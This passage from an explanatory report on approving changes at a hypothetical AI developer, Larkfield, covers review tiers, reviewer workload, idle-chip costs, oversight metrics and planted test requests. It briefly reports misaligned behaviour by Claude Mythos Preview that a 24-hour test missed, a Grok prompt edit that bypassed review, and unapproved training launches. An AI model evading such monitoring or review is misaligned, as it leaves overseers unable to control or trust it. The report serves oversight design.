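A very similar edit went wrong in April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company added word limits to the system prompt of its coding tool after several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. When staff later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the limits four days after release. Two reviewers reading the new line would probably have missed the problem too. Larkfield therefore runs its whole test suite with and without the new line before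 the reviewers see the request. If they approve it, 1% of users get the new prompt for two days before everyone else does. Anthropic adopted similar measures, including broad tests for every prompt change to the tool and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the model less capable.

The last request is to let all of Larkfield's internal agents use a new model that has already passed its tests for use by a small team. The request involves no training and does not make the model more capable, so it is Tier 4 only because of the wider access.

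Anthropic introduced a 24-hour test at this point for Claude Mythos Preview. A small group had access while staff from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen kinds of check, including replaying a week of real prompts from internal coding agents. They found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic said the test missed this because it included too few long tasks, limiting access also limited the variety of situations, and the 24-hour window drew attention to the most blatant failures.

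OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, then restored it in limited form after adding new tests and monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions.

Larkfield's approvers therefore open the model to agents in stages. They approve a day of tests, followed by two weeks in which 50 employees run closely monitored agents that can't alter live systems. Other agents can use the model only if the approvers sign again after seeing the results. The whole permission expires after 60 days.

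### How much reviewers' time the scheme needs

Larkfield's 950 individual reviews cover 4.75% of its launches. A share that small can still account for most of the computation. On the cluster that Konishi and colleagues studied, the 3.3% of jobs that ran on 17 or more servers used 73.3% of the chip time. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found a more uneven split on one cluster at Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2023, where pre-training was 3.2% of jobs and used 94% of chip time. Another 92.9% of jobs were evaluations, which don't change any weights. But neither study measured danger, and the virus fine-tune would have been among the small jobs.

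At the Royal Bank of Canada, about four people review each change, according to Arulpragasam and colleagues. If each of the four takes the bank's average of ten minutes, Larkfield's workload would be:

950 requests × 4 approvers × 10 minutes = 38,000 minutes, or about 633 hours a quarter

That is little more than one full-time job (520 working hours a quarter). But the bank's reviewers mostly look up dependencies and past incidents for familiar kinds of change. A frontier run has few precedents, and its approvers have to judge a safety case, a forecast, the security plan and the data. Reading 1,000 training documents at a minute each takes almost 17 hours. An estimate by tier is more realistic.

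| Tier | Requests a quarter (assumed) | People on each (assumed) | Hours per person (assumed) | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 1 | 0.5 | 400 |
| 3 | 140 | 2 | 3 | 840 |
| 4 | 10 | 4, including the dissenter | 40 | 1,600 |
| All | 950 | | | 2,840 |

Larkfield would need the equivalent of five or six full-time reviewers, and ten requests would take more than half of their time. This estimate excludes prompt edits and changes of audience, which aren't job launches.

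Larkfield may also run unrealistically few jobs. Li and colleagues counted more than 28,000 jobs in one week on a single ByteDance cluster, a rate of about 364,000 a quarter. If 4.75% of those needed review, the roughly 17,300 requests would take about 11,500 hours even at the bank's pace. A developer of that size would have to approve many more types of job in advance and approve related experiments in batches.

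### What a wait costs

Suppose the frontier run waits 5.5 days for approval, the average calculated earlier for a weekly board, while its 10,000 chips stand idle. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the cost is:

10,000 chips × 132 hours × $2 = $2.64 million

This would add about 18% to the $14.4 million cost of the run. The assumed price of $2 an hour is also fairly low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October price at which the wait would cost $3.6 million. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median on-demand price of the newest chips at $5.45 an hour in November 2026, which would raise the cost to $7.2 million. If the approvers took their full ten working days (two weeks), the idle chips would cost $6.7 million even at $2 an hour.

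Larkfield avoids most of this cost by reviewing the run before anyone reserves the chips. Li and colleagues point out that a queued job wastes no chip time, because the scheduler hasn't yet assigned it any chips. Larkfield's team needs six weeks to prepare its data, and it files the request at the end of the third week. The approvers have until the end of the fifth week to decide, and the scheduler won't accept a reservation of this size without their decision.

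Some of the data will change after the review, so just before launch the approvers check only the changes and sign the final list of files. If this takes four hours with the chips idle, it costs $80,000. Running other jobs on the chips during that time may avoid the cost. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, low-priority jobs used capacity that pre-training had left spare.

Larkfield should keep a list of useful jobs that can take over the chips at short notice when a run stops partway through, and it should budget for hold points that overrun.

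### Measuring whether the scheme works

DORA suggests measuring how long changes wait for outside approval and what share of changes need it at each level of risk, and asking staff whether they are confident of getting a change approved in time. Larkfield needs further measures, because a scheme could do well on all of these and still miss a dangerous run.

| Measure | Warning sign (assumed limits) | How it could mislead |
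|---|---|---|
| Waiting time, by tier | More than one request in ten misses its deadline | Waits also fall when reviewers approve requests unread, or when teams have to "discuss" a request before they may file it |
| Share of requests altered or refused | None in Tiers 3 and 4 for a whole quarter | Careful preparation lowers the share, and trivial corrections raise it |
| Changes later found in too low a tier | More than 1% of a random sample | Counting only changes that caused visible trouble misses hidden ones |
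| Unapproved launches | Any at all | Zero may mean that the log doesn't cover every chip |
| Use of the urgent route | One team uses it repeatedly, or use rises before launches | A low figure may mean that staff are afraid to stop a run |
| Planted faults that reviewers catch | Fewer than three in four | Reviewers may recognise the tests, and small numbers vary by chance |

To look for changes in too low a tier, somebody outside the project re-scores 300 of the roughly 19,000 Tier 1 launches each quarter. Even if they find no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 1%, or about 190 launches, because a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of missing errors that common (0.99³⁰⁰). Larkfield should therefore also search specifically for the jobs most likely to be in the wrong tier, such as those just below a cut-off. It should also record how serious each mistake was, because a count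 alone can make a serious problem look minor. Simmons & Simmons reports that changes caused only 7.4% of customer-facing incidents in the FCA's sample but 24% of the high-severity ones.

To detect unapproved launches, Larkfield compares the scheduler's log with the chips' electricity use. A job started outside the scheduler would not appear in the log but would still draw power. The company also compares the live system prompt with the approved one every few minutes, because the person who edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 bypassed the review.

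The developer should count emergency changes by type, because ten stopped runs in a quarter may suggest that staff feel free to act, while ten urgent requests to loosen a filter would be concerning.

### Planting test requests

Planted requests help show whether a low refusal rate comes from good requests or inattentive reviewers. Larkfield's internal auditors write 12 a quarter, each with a fault that a competent reviewer should find, and submit them through employees who have agreed to help. One might contain 50 altered conversations that favour a supplier, and another might describe the starting model incorrectly. The scheduler has a sealed list of the planted files and will not run them, even if reviewers approve them.

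In 2007 GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reported using this method on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses radioactive materials. Its investigators obtained a licence for a bogus company. They also applied to a state regulator but withdrew when its examiners said they would visit the company's office first, which was their standard practice. The commission suspended its licensing programme because of the investigation.

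In a later test, GAO set up three fictitious companies, rented empty premises for them and applied for licences just below the limit for a stricter category. Two of the applications failed. The third succeeded, and the investigators used that licence to get sellers to commit to supplying several batches that together exceeded the limit.

The site visit could have exposed a false application because the examiners planned to look beyond the paperwork, and a reviewer at an AI developer can do the same by opening the training data. The later test found a gap that appeared only when somebody added up separate purchases. Larkfield should therefore plant some split requests too, such as two runs on the same lineage that are each below 10²⁴ FLOP but exceed it together.

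Twelve tests are too few to measure the reviewers' success rate precisely. If they catch nine, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%. After a year at the same rate, with 36 caught out of 48, the range narrows to about 60% to 86%. A single miss can still be worth acting on if it reveals a missing check.

Planted requests take up reviewers' time, and people who feel tricked may become hostile to the scheme. Larkfield tells its staff that the tests exist and doesn't punish anyone for missing one. To prevent an insider from passing off a real attempt as a test, the auditors give the sealed list to the directors' committee before filing any of the requests. Any request that isn't on the list is treated as real, even if its author later says it was a test.

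### Moving a type of change up or down

Any reviewer can immediately move a type of change up a tier by giving a reason. Good reasons include a harmful failure, a planted fault that nobody caught, a sample showing that the type's tier is too low, and a new tool that lets the model do more. Only the affected type should move, in keeping with DORA's warning about adding process after failures.

Moving a type down takes more evidence. Larkfield requires 60 requests in a row with no changes by reviewers and no problems found afterwards, in line with the earlier calculation for standard changes. A failure must also do little damage and be easy to undo. The current tier's approvers decide, and a type moves down only one tier at a time. Changes to safeguards, monitoring and the approval system can never move into Tier 1.

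A clean record proves little if the reviewers weren't paying attention, so they must also have caught the faults planted in requests of that type. A heavy workload is a good reason to look for types that qualify to move down, but it isn't enough to justify moving one.

Some useful changes are too rare to meet the test. The monthly fine-tune of a customer-service model, for example, would need five years to reach 60 requests, so the approvers can use a predetermined change control plan for it instead.

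Every downward move expires after a year. It also ends if the company replaces the underlying model with a more capable one, because the 60 successful requests were changes to the old model.
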